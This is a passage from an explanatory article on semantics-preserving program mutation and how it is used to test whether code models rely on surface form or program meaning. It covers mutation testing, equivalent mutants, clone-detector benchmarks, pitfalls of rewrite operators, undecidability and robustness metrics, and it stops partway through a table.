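# Semantics-preserving program mutation as a test of whether code models rely on surface form or meaning

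## Programs, their meaning, and tests that change only the text

A computer program is a text that a machine can carry out. A programmer can rename the variables, delete the comments and swap one kind of loop for another without changing the results. Semantics-preserving program mutation makes such changes deliberately, following set rules. The idea of mutating programs comes from software testing, where it is about 50 years old. Researchers now use it to test machine-learning models that read and write code, because a model that relies on what a program does has no reason to change its answer when only the program's wording has changed.

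### One function and two edits

The Python function below takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the even ones.

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, so the condition in the fourth line holds only for even numbers. Given `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the function returns 6.

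A program's semantics, or behaviour, is what it returns, what errors it raises and what it does to the outside world (writing a file, for instance) on every possible input. Its surface form consists of the features of the text that can change without affecting its behaviour, such as names, comments, layout and the choice of a `for` loop over a `while` loop. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, further distinguish a program's outward functionality from its internal operations and data flow, since two implementations can produce the same results in different ways. A test that runs the program and looks at the results can check only its outward functionality, which is what "behaviour" refers to here.

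A mutation operator is a rule that makes one defined kind of small edit, and the program that comes out is a mutant. An operator that renames local variables might turn `total` into `acc` wherever it occurs:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    acc = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            acc += n
    return acc
```

This mutant preserves meaning because it behaves like the original on every input. Another operator replaces one comparison with another, and might turn the fourth line of the original into `if n % 2 != 0:`. The function would then add up the odd numbers and return 4 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. A mutant changes meaning if its behavior differs on even one input, and these two versions still return the same result on many others, such as 0 for an empty list and 4 for `[3, 1, 4]`. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it changes meaning, since the renaming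 touched three lines and the comparison change replaced a single character.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, describe code as having two channels, a structure that fixes its formal behaviour and names that convey intent to people. A human reader can tell from the name `sum_even` what the function is for before reading its code. The computer would run the function just as well under the name `f17`, provided that every call to it used the new name.

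### Planting bugs to test the tests

Programmers check their software with a test suite, a collection of inputs and the expected result for each. Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is by planting small bugs in the program and counting how many the suite detects. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the method to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton and to publications later that decade by DeMillo and colleagues and by Hamlet.

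The procedure starts by running the test suite on the original program, which must pass every test. A tool then generates mutants, each with one small edit, and runs the suite on every one. A mutant is "killed" if any test result changes and "survives" otherwise. Suppose the suite for `sum_even` has one test, which checks that `[3, 1, 4]` gives 4. The mutant with `!=` passes this test and survives, which shows that the suite can miss a bug. Adding a second test, which checks that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 6, kills the mutant.

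Real bugs are often more complicated than a swapped comparison, so the method relies on two hypotheses that DeMillo and colleagues proposed in 1978 to justify using small planted faults in their place. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, which a few small edits would fix. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to detect all the simple faults will also detect most complicated ones. Jia and Harman report experiments by Offutt in which tests built to kill mutants with a single edit also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three, though the experiments covered only a few programs.

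Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, survive every test because they behave exactly like the original program, so their survival is not evidence about the quality of the test suite. Changing the comparison in `sum_even` from `==` to `<=` produces an equivalent mutant in Python, where the remainder of a whole number divided by 2 is always 0 or 1, so "at most 0" and "equal to 0" select the same numbers. The same edit would be a bug in Java, where `-3 % 2` is -1, because the function would add negative odd numbers. Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, gave a simpler example, in which a variable is set to minus zero instead of zero.

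Equivalent mutants are a nuisance for testers because they can distort the mutation score, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones. If equivalent mutants are counted by mistake, even a perfect test suite can't reach 100%. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. The range is wide partly because the share depends heavily on how a tool makes its mutants. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, put the usual figure for rule-based tools at 10 to 15%. Their own system used a language model to write the bugs. Of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, the system classified only 4,660 as behaving differently from the original.

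No tool can filter out every equivalent mutant, that is, every mutant that behaves the same as the original program. Baldwin and Sayward proved this using a program that contains two arbitrary routines and begins with a jump to the first. A mutation operator redirects the jump to the second. The mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when the two routines do the same thing, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of routines. They proposed using rules from optimising compilers to recognise some equivalent mutants. An optimising compiler rewrites a program into a faster one with the same behaviour, so it already needs rules for when a rewrite is safe. The same rules can also be used to generate equivalent mutants. A tool that makes only edits known in advance to preserve behaviour doesn't need to test whether each mutant is equivalent.

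### Tests without a known right answer

The test suite for `sum_even` and its mutation score both depend on someone knowing that the even numbers in `[1, 2, 3, 4]` add up to 6. For many programs, nobody knows the correct output, or finding it takes too much work. In testing, an oracle is a mechanism for determining whether an output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round it. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a person can hardly verify that the route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. So the tester runs the program in both directions and compares the distances. If they differ, the program has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing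 the true distance.

A metamorphic relation is a required relation between a program's outputs on two related inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives a smaller example, that negating a number leaves its square unchanged, and notes that once a person has written the relation, a machine can apply it to any number of inputs. For `sum_even`, neither reversing the list nor adding an odd number to the list should change the result. The faulty version with `!=` sums the odd numbers instead, so it satisfies the first relation but violates the second. A violation therefore shows that something is wrong, but a program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong on every list that matters.

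Metamorphic testing is well suited to machine-learning models, since labelled answers for them are scarce. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, with relations such as "a paraphrase of the input should not change the output", and found violations in 18% of cases on average. When they checked 937 of the violations by hand, only around 62% were real faults. False alarms can arise because paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, and because two differently worded outputs can both be acceptable. Code has less of this problem, because the rules of the programming language determine whether renaming a variable changes what a program does.

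### Four grades of similar code

Programmers copy code, adapt it, and often write code that a colleague has already written. The resulting similar fragments are called clones, and a clone detector judges whether two fragments are clones. Developers use clone detectors to find duplicated code and to apply a bug fix to every copy. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) describes the four customary types of clone. The examples in the table are all clones of the line `if n % 2 == 0: total += n`, except the last, which replaces the whole loop.

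| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | `if n % 2 == 0: total += n  # even` |
| 2 | Names and literal values as well | `if k % 2 == 0: acc += k` |
| 3 | Some statements as well | `if n % 2 == 0: total += n; seen += 1` |
| 4 | Most of the text, though the job is the same | `total = sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)` |

The first three types are defined by similarity of text and don't require the same behaviour; only type 4 is defined by what the code does. Because type 2 allows different literal values, `if k % 3 == 0: acc += k` is also a type 2 clone of the original line, even though it adds up multiples of three. The border between types 3 and 4 is also vague because, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul note, the usual definitions set no limit on how many statements may differ in a type 3 clone.

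In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) sort clone detectors by method. Some work on tokens (the individual words and symbols), some on syntax trees that show how expressions nest, and some on graphs of how values and control pass through the program. Others prompt a language model. Renaming the variable `total` changes the tokens but not the shape of the tree, so the same rewrite can affect one detector but not another. Xu and colleagues count it as a lack of robustness when renaming a local variable makes a detector reverse a correct verdict. Sets of rewriting operators built to test this kind of robustness already exist.

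### From small classifiers to agents

A code model is any model that has learned from source code. Early code models were small, and each did one job. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 14 million methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) to predict a method's name from its body. The network received the body as a set of paths through its syntax tree and condensed them into a single list of numbers. Other early models include learned clone detectors that classify a pair of code fragments as clones or not.

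Large language models came next. They are trained on huge collections of text and code and can write programs from a description in English. OpenAI introduced an early one, Codex, along with HumanEval, a set of programming problems where each solution is graded by running it. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, success rates on HumanEval rose from single digits to over 95%.

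The newest kind of code model is the coding agent, a language model that works over many steps on a repository (all the files that make up a piece of software). It runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a large toolkit for JavaScript programmers, from another programming language to Rust, with a pre-release Claude model doing much of the work. The meaning of "the same answer" depends on the kind of model. A classifier gives the same answer if its verdict doesn't change, but two summaries from a language model can differ in wording and agree in substance, and an agent may fix the same bug with two quite different patches.

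### Right answers for the wrong reason

A high score on any of these tasks does not show how the model reached its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its common name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The word "shortcut" is also used for the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the right answer in the training or test data but is not what the task is about.

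In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. In a more realistic example, a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. An ordinary test set cannot expose such a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same coincidence. Exposing the shortcut requires test data in which its link to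 the answer has been broken.

In code, the obvious candidate is the name. Most functions called `sum_even` do add up even numbers, so a model could describe them correctly without using the loop. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul mention that Yu and colleagues (2022) found that a simple linear model that only matched identifier names scored well on the type 4 clones in BigCloneBench, a widely used collection of Java clones. But relying on names is often sensible, as Shen and colleagues point out. Good names help programmers find defects faster, and misleading cues in code give people false first impressions too. A model that relies on the name goes wrong when the name doesn't match what the code does.

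Renaming breaks the link between name and behaviour without changing the behaviour, and other meaning-preserving edits do the same for layout or the choice of loop. Mutation testing discards the equivalent mutants that such edits produce, but they can be used to test a code model by checking whether its answer stays the same as for the original program. It is harder to tell how much a changed answer proves about why the model gave it.

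## Where the operators come from, and which ones preserve behaviour

A mutant is a fair test of a code model only if it behaves like the original, and many published operators do not guarantee that. The best-documented set comes from research on clone detectors, where there was good reason to let behaviour change.

### Planting clones to test clone detectors

A clone detector's recall is the share of a system's clones that it finds. Measuring recall requires a complete list of those clones, which nobody has for real software. Even Cook, a small program with 1,244 functions, contains nearly a million function pairs to inspect. When Bellon and colleagues built an early benchmark from the reports of six tools, checking just 2% of the candidate clones took 77 hours.

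Roy and Cordy (2008), in *Towards a Mutation-Based Automatic Framework for Evaluating Code Clone Detection Tools*, proposed to avoid this work by borrowing from mutation testing. A tester who plants a bug knows where it is, and the same goes for a tester who plants a clone. Roy and Cordy (2009), in *A Mutation/Injection-Based Automatic Framework for Evaluating Code Clone Detection Tools*, developed the idea further. The first working version tested only variants of one detector, NiCad. Svajlenko and Roy, in *The Mutation and Injection Framework*, then generalised it so that it can evaluate most detectors, on code in Java, C or C#. Their procedure has five steps:

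1. Pick a random function or block from a large collection of real code.
2. Copy it and apply a mutation operator to the copy. The original and the copy are now a clone pair of known type.
3. Inject the pair into a separate software system, pasting the two halves into different files.
4. Run the clone detector on that system.
5. Score 1 if the detector reports the planted pair and 0 if it does not.

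A detector's recall for one operator is its average score over many fragments and injection points. Svajlenko and Roy used 250 fragments, 15 operators and 10 injection points for each pairing of fragment and operator, which makes 37,500 altered systems. They repeated this for whole functions and smaller blocks in each language, and scored ten detectors on the resulting 225,000 planted clones.

Several precautions keep the scores comparable. Each pair goes into its own fresh copy of the system so that planted clones cannot interact. If any operator fails on a fragment, the framework drops that fragment for every operator. The edit must lie some distance from the ends of the fragment, and the detector must report a stretch of code that includes the edit, so it gets no credit for matching only the unchanged code.

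"Kill" means almost the opposite here of what it means in mutation testing. In a 2008 poster on the framework, Roy and Cordy count a mutant as killed when the detector recognises it as a clone despite the difference.

### Fifteen edits that programmers make to copied code

The operators imitate the edits programmers make after copying and pasting code. Roy and Cordy collected such edits from the research literature and compared them with copied functions in open-source software. The framework classifies each operator only by the type of clone it produces. The last column of the table adds a judgement about whether the operator preserves behaviour.

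| Operator | Edit | Clone type | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mCW_A` | Adds a space or tab between two tokens | 1 | Yes |
| `mCW_R` | Removes a redundant space or tab | 1 | Yes |
| `mCC_BT` | Adds a `/* */` comment between two tokens | 1 | Yes |
| `mCC_EOL` | Adds a `//` comment at the end of a line | 1 | Yes |
| `mCF_A` | Adds a line break between two tokens | 1 | Yes |
| `mCF_R` | Removes a line break | 1 | Yes |
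| `mSRI` | Renames an identifier wherever it occurs | 2 | Yes, if nothing outside the fragment uses the name |
| `mARI` | Renames a single occurrence of an identifier | 2 | No |
| `mRL_N` | Changes a number | 2 | No |
| `mRL_S` | Changes a string or character | 2 | No |
| `mSIL` | Adds a parameter to a call or signature | 3 | No |
| `mSDL` | Deletes a parameter from a call or signature | 3 | No |
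| `mIL` | Inserts a line with one statement | 3 | No |
| `mDL` | Deletes a line | 3 | No |
| `mML` | Puts a line inside an `if` statement | 3 | No |

Seven of the 15 operators preserve behaviour and eight generally do not. A mutant from the second group can still be equivalent to the original by chance, for instance if the mutation deletes a line that sets a variable the program never reads. Whether an operator preserves behaviour also depends on the language. Java, C and C# mostly ignore layout, but Python uses indentation and line breaks to mark where blocks and statements end, so a misplaced tab can break a Python program. Even in Java, removing the line break after a `//` comment would make the next line of code part of the comment.

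Svajlenko and Roy illustrate the method with a function that computes a factorial and prints its input. Three operators add a line break, add a comment and change a string. The copy is a type 2 clone and returns the same number, but its behaviour has changed because it prints a different message.

Many of the planted clones have no behaviour to compare. The framework ensures that the altered files are syntactically correct, but they may not compile, because the pasted code can refer to variables and functions that the new system lacks. Most clone detectors only analyse the source text, so this does not affect the measurement.

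These operators suited their original purpose because, as Roy and Cordy explain, they imitate cloning, whereas the operators of mutation testing imitate bugs. A programmer usually copies code that almost does the job and then changes a constant or adds a condition. A developer who fixes a bug in the original still needs to find the altered copy. The definitions of type 2 and type 3 clones allow such changes, so the label "clone" remains correct when the behaviour changes. Researchers have since applied the same 15 operators to neural clone detectors. If a detector is meant to identify equal behaviour, a changed verdict may be correct for mutants from eight of the operators.

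The early designs also included operators for type 4 clones, which are supposed to perform the same computation. One operator replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop, but the example on Roy and Cordy's poster contains a mistake. The loop counter increases only inside an `if` that tests for even numbers, so it stays at 1 and the loop never ends for any limit of 1 or more. The example was only an illustration, and the later set of 15 operators has none for type 4 clones, but such mistakes are typical of rewrites that look obviously safe.

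### Rewrites designed to keep behaviour the same

Researchers who test code models mostly use other operators. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 28 publications that describe semantics-preserving rewrites. Renaming variables appears in 25 of them, adding dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) in 12, and turning `for` loops into `while` loops in nine.

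Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, wrote 14 operators for Python in order to test coding agents. One swaps the two branches of an `if` statement and negates the condition. Another unrolls a loop by writing out its first round separately, so that `while test(): step()` becomes:

```python
while test():
    step()
    while test():
        step()
    break
```

The program calls `test()` the same number of times as before, which matters if the call has a side effect, such as reading the next line of a file.

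According to Mahmud and colleagues, the difficult part is stating when each rewrite is safe. This is easier for a short function, because all its variables are in view and often only the returned value matters. In a repository, other files may depend on a name, and a single variant can contain thousands of edits, so a rule that fails only in rare cases will fail somewhere.

**Renaming.** Python lets a caller pass arguments by name:

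```python
def price(amount, rate):
    return amount * rate

price(amount=100, rate=2)
```

If an operator renames `rate` to `factor` inside the function, the call on the last line fails, and that call may be in another file. Reflection, which means that a program inspects its own structure while it runs, causes similar trouble for purely local names:

```python
def report(items):
    total = len(items)
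    return "{total} items".format(**locals())
```

Here the code uses `locals()` to look up the function's variables by name. If you rename `total` to `acc`, the text still refers to `total`, so Python raises an error.

Mahmud and colleagues therefore severely restrict their renaming operator. It does not rename parameters, loop variables, any variable that receives a value more than once, or several other groups. Read strictly, these rules leave nothing to rename in the function `sum_even` from the previous section, because `numbers` is a parameter, `n` is a loop variable, and `total` receives a value in two places. The rules make renaming safer but also exclude many harmless edits.

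**Replacing `for` with `while`.** A common recipe counts through the positions of a list:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(numbers):
    n = numbers[i]
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total += n
    i += 1
```

This works for lists. The original `sum_even` also accepts generators, which produce their values one at a time and have no length, but the new version fails on them at `len(numbers)`. The recipe also fails if the loop contains a `continue` statement. In a `for` loop, `continue` moves on to the next number, but here it skips `i += 1`, so the loop repeats forever. The operator in *A Jagged Frontier* handles both cases by fetching the next value until none is left. It skips loops where the program has redefined a built-in name that the new code relies on.

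**Reordering operands.** Addition seems safe to reorder, but in Python `+` also joins strings, and `"ab" + "cd"` differs from `"cd" + "ab"`. Whole numbers can cause trouble too if computing them has a side effect. Suppose `a` is the list `[1, 2]`, and `a.pop()` removes its last element and returns it:

```python
a.pop() + 10 * a.pop()    # 2 + 10 * 1 = 12
10 * a.pop() + a.pop()    # 10 * 2 + 1 = 21
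```

Mahmud and colleagues swap operands only if a type checker can establish that both have suitable types, such as numbers. As they describe it, this condition does not mention side effects. Calls to two functions that each print a line and return a number would seem to satisfy it, but swapping them reverses the order of the printed lines. Mahmud and colleagues never reorder the operands of `and` and `or`, because Python evaluates the right-hand side only when it needs to. Swapping the operands of `xs and xs[0] > 0`, for example, would make it raise an error when `xs` is an empty list.

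**Adding dead code.** Even code that never runs can change what a program does:

```python
rate = 2

def double(x):
    if False:
        rate = 0
    return x * rate
```

`double(5)` returns 10 without the `if False` block but fails with it. Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere, even on a line that never runs, so `return x * rate` looks for a local `rate` that has no value. Mahmud and colleagues give their unused variables names that do not clash with any in the function. They also skip functions that inspect their own variables, and they do not add unused methods to classes that control or inspect their own contents.

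### Three standards of "preserving"

Papers on code models use "semantics-preserving" in at least three senses. The strictest is equal behaviour on every input. Mahmud and colleagues specify that if either version halts, the other must halt too. Running time does not count, so a slower mutant can qualify.

A weaker standard requires only that every test in a test suite have the same outcome before and after the rewrite. Mahmud and colleagues state the strict definition but use the weaker one in practice.

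The third standard requires only that a transformation preserve the correct label for the task. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, studied models that judge whether a function contains a security flaw. They call a transformation *t* semantic-preserving if *g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*) for all code *c* in the dataset, where *g*(*c*) is the true label of *c*. Under this definition, a transformation may change what a function computes, as long as it doesn't change whether the function is vulnerable.

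The label that a mutation must preserve depends on the task. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) studies models that predict the type of each expression, such as number or text. In one example, renaming a variable from `hex` to `color` left all the types unchanged but changed the model's predictions. Replacing one number with another would also preserve the types, even though it could change the program's results.

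The table shows how the three standards apply to `sum_even`. The test suite has one test, which checks that `[3, 1, 4]` gives 4, and the task is to predict whether the function returns a number or text.

| Edit | Every input | Test suite | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `total` to `acc` | Same | Same | Same |
| Replace `==` with `!=` | Different | Same | Same |
| Return `total + 1` | Different | Different | Same |
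| Return `str(total)`, the sum as text | Different | Different | Different |

A mutation can preserve behaviour on every input and still change the label, because some labels describe the code's text. For example, renaming a variable in one of two identical functions changes the pair from a type 1 clone to a type 2 clone. A test suite can also miss a change of label. A patch for an integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its storage, may affect only very large inputs. If the suite has no such inputs, the vulnerable and patched versions both pass.

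To test whether a model relies on what a program does, the mutated program must behave the same as the original on every input. Preserving the label is enough to test whether a vulnerability detector stays accurate when code changes in irrelevant ways.

### Why nobody can check every pair

Baldwin and Sayward's proof about equivalent mutants rests on a more general fact: no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. *Auto-SPT* (2025), a paper on generating such rewrites automatically, attributes this to a theorem by Rice from 1953 and points out that it also rules out a perfect clone detector. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial question about what programs compute. For equivalence, a short argument is enough:

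```python
def f(x):
    return 0

def g(x):
    run(program, data)
    return 0
```

Suppose `run` executes some other program on fixed data and discards its output and any errors. If that program stops, `g` returns 0 for every `x`, just like `f`. If it never stops, `g` never returns. The two functions are therefore equivalent exactly when the other program stops. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

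The result does not rule out checkers that sometimes return "don't know", or proofs about particular pairs of programs. In practice, researchers rely on restricted rewrites, tests and machine-checked proofs.

A restricted rewrite preserves behaviour by construction. *Soliduzz* (2026) describes a tool that looks for bugs in compilers for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The tool applies a rewrite only when preconditions guarantee that the values it later compares cannot change. Such rewrites can be chained without a new check, because if each step preserves those values, so does the whole sequence. But the guarantee covers only the compared values, and a mistake in the preconditions undermines every mutant that depends on them.

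Tests can reveal such mistakes. In differential testing, a tester runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, without needing to know which results are correct. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) uses this method to filter computer-generated rewrites. It tries each candidate on programs with predictable inputs and outputs, and discards any that produces a difference. Mahmud and colleagues likewise ran the test suites of three large projects after applying each of their operators, and no test outcome changed. They note that this is not a proof, since the tests do not cover everything. They tested each operator separately. For combinations, they argue that if every step preserves behaviour, the result does too. That argument requires each operator to preserve behaviour on every program it is applied to, including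 programs that another operator has already altered, and the tests on unaltered projects do not establish this.

A machine-checked argument gives more assurance. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) applies the idea to Scratch, a language in which beginners build programs from coloured blocks. One program proposes rewrites, and a separate checker accepts only those whose certificate shows they are safe, so nobody has to trust the first program. The checker accepted at least one rewrite in 283 of 300 projects. Most of the accepted rewrites only removed comments or unused material such as images, rather than changing the running code. The checker also needed an audit, which found errors that its developers then fixed.

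### An audit of published operators

Hort and colleagues examined how well published operators preserve behaviour as claimed. They collected 28 publications describing 94 different transformations. Nineteen of the publications share their code, and seven of those can handle C or C++, the languages of the dataset they wanted to use. Dropping publications with only one transformation left four collections of code with 39 transformations in total. They applied each transformation to real functions and manually checked up to 20 of its results.

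Of the 39 transformations, 23 changed the behaviour of at least one function they processed. None of the other 16 came from NatGen, one of the four collections. Five of the 16 came from Risse and Böhme's code, and these only change spacing and comments or add code that never runs.

One of the faulty transformations moves the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it. In C, two loops might share a counter:

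```c
int k;
for (k = 0; k < 3; k++) send();
for (k = 0; k < 3; k++) check();
```

The transformation changes the first loop to `for (int k = 0; ...)` and deletes the line above it. `k` now exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop refers to an undefined variable. A compiler would report this error, but it would not detect a mutant that compiles and computes something else.

One bad result was enough to exclude a transformation, so the 23 excluded transformations may have worked on most other functions. The count therefore does not mean that 59% of published mutants are wrong. Some of the transformations also came from different settings. For example, one collection's renaming operator did not allow for functions with embedded assembly code, which occur in this dataset. But the check could also have been too lenient. A transformation that goes wrong in 5% of cases has a 36% chance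 of passing 20 checks, so some of the 16 that passed may be faulty too, as Hort and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness.

They then used the 16 remaining operators to test VulBERTa and PLBART, two language models that classify C functions as vulnerable or not. The test set had 2,732 functions, with an average of 6.3 mutants each. The models' predictions changed in 49% of cases, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin flips, and the changes went in both directions about equally often.

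Their main aim was to turn this instability to use. If a model wavers between answers, a vote among its answers for the original and the mutants might be more reliable than a single one. They tried majority votes, averages of the predicted probabilities, and weighted sums with weights tuned on separate data. None of them beat the better model on its own:

| Method | VulBERTa | PLBART |
|---|---|---|
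| Original function only | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Majority vote with mutants, ties count as "not vulnerable" | 51.4% | 48.1% |
| Average with mutants | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Best weighted sum with mutants | 52.3% | 59.2% |

About 54% of the functions in the whole dataset are not vulnerable, so always answering "not vulnerable" would score roughly as well as most of these votes, or better. Combining both models and all the mutants reached 60.6% at best. The most accurate combination, at 62.5%, averaged the two models' predictions for the original function and used no mutants.

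## What a changed or unchanged answer can show

Hort and colleagues tested two vulnerability detectors, which changed their verdict on 49% of mutants. The verdicts therefore depended on the text of the code, but this alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned a shortcut, because an answer can change for several other reasons. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, since a model that ignores the code never changes its answer.

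### Measuring change

Let *f* be a code model, *P* a program and *T* a transformation that preserves its behaviour. The model is invariant on this pair if

*f*(*T*(*P*)) = *f*(*P*).

This equation is a metamorphic relation, and the prediction change rate is the share of mutants for which it fails. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) measured this rate for code2vec and two other neural networks that predict Java method names. In one `compareTo` method, renaming the parameter `other` to `var0` changed code2vec's prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`.

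In some tasks, the right answer has to change along with the text. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026), two language models read code that describes computer hardware and wrote assertions, which are formal statements of what the hardware must do. If a transformation renames the signal `valid` to `id_000`, a correct assertion has to use the new name, so Aditi translated the names back before scoring.

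The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the mutants. Unlike the prediction change rate, it requires knowing the right answers, and it can stay small while many predictions change. In Rabin and colleagues' largest dataset, renaming a variable changed 42% of code2vec's predictions, mostly from one wrong method name to another, so its accuracy fell only from 18.7% to 16.8%.

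Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because answers that become right offset those that become wrong. The table gives Aditi's results for 295 assertions before and after renaming.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 185 | 128 |
| Right before, wrong after | 21 | 31 |
| Wrong before, right after | 18 | 60 |
| Wrong before and after | 71 | 76 |
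| Accuracy before | 69.8% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after | 68.8% | 63.7% |
| Share of right answers lost | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Share of all answers that flipped | 13.2% | 30.8% |

Qwen's accuracy fell by only one point, although 39 answers flipped. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by almost ten points, even though nearly a fifth of its right answers became wrong. The assertions came from just 40 programs, and the 95% confidence intervals for both accuracy changes include zero.

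Researchers who compress language models to make them cheaper to run have met the same problem. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting flips, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In an example from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of two compressed versions differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong between them and 8.54% went from wrong to right.

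### Average case and worst case

These measures all average over mutants. A worst-case measure instead gives credit for a task only if the model succeeds on every mutant of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, used this approach to test models that write code. They made *s* random variants of each prompt and defined Robust Pass as the share of prompts for which the model solves all *s* variants. Robust Drop is the relative fall from the ordinary pass rate:

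Robust Drop = (Pass − Robust Pass) / Pass.

With randomly sampled answers, a worst-case score falls as the number of mutants grows, even if mutation doesn't make the task harder. Suppose a model solves any version of a task with probability 0.9, independently each time. The probability that it solves all five mutants is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which gives a Robust Drop of 34%. A fair baseline would be five runs on the original, with credit only if all five succeed.

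In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand most perturbations rather than all. The equivalent compromise for code would be to measure the share of tasks for which a model solves, say, at least 95% of the mutants.

The choice of measure affects how to spend a limited number of runs. Mahmud and colleagues show that the best way to estimate average performance is to run the model once on each of many mutants. Let σ² be the variance of the success probability from one mutant to another, and ν the average variance between runs on the same mutant. With *R* runs in total and *K* runs per mutant, the variance of the estimated average is

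(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*.

Suppose the model solves half of the mutants with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, so that σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. Twenty runs on 20 different mutants give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while five runs on each of four mutants give about 14. But finding the hardest mutant requires repeated runs on each mutant, because a single failure may be bad luck.

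### Random variation between runs

Language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same program can give different answers. The differences can be large for coding agents, which take many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how random the draw is, and ran each combination ten times. Among the ten identical runs of each combination, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, partly because of rounding differences and the way servers group requests.

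Mahmud and colleagues point out that one success on the original and one failure on a mutant do not show that the mutation caused the failure. To test whether variation between runs explains the difference, one can run the model repeatedly on both the original and the mutants and check whether it succeeds less often on the mutants. Detecting small effects takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point difference on their benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point difference about 36.

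Reruns are less informative if the model gives nearly the same output every time. Aditi used temperature 0, so the flips in the table are probably not just differences between runs. But even then, the model may be close to a tie between two answers, and almost any edit could change which one it gives. A control edit, such as an extra blank line, would show how many answers change for this reason.

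### Keeping only the tasks a model has solved

If a model's answers vary between runs, testing robustness only on tasks it has solved creates an apparent drop in accuracy, because the model would fail some of those tasks on a second run even without mutation. Selecting tasks this way can seem sensible because a model that fails on the original program can't do worse on the mutated one.

Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of solving each of 500 tasks and a 0.5 probability of solving each of another 500, and mutation does not change these probabilities. A researcher runs the model once on every original task, keeps the tasks it solved, and runs it once on a mutant of each.

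| | Tasks | Original solved | Mutant also solved | Mutant failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Probability 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 530 | 170 |

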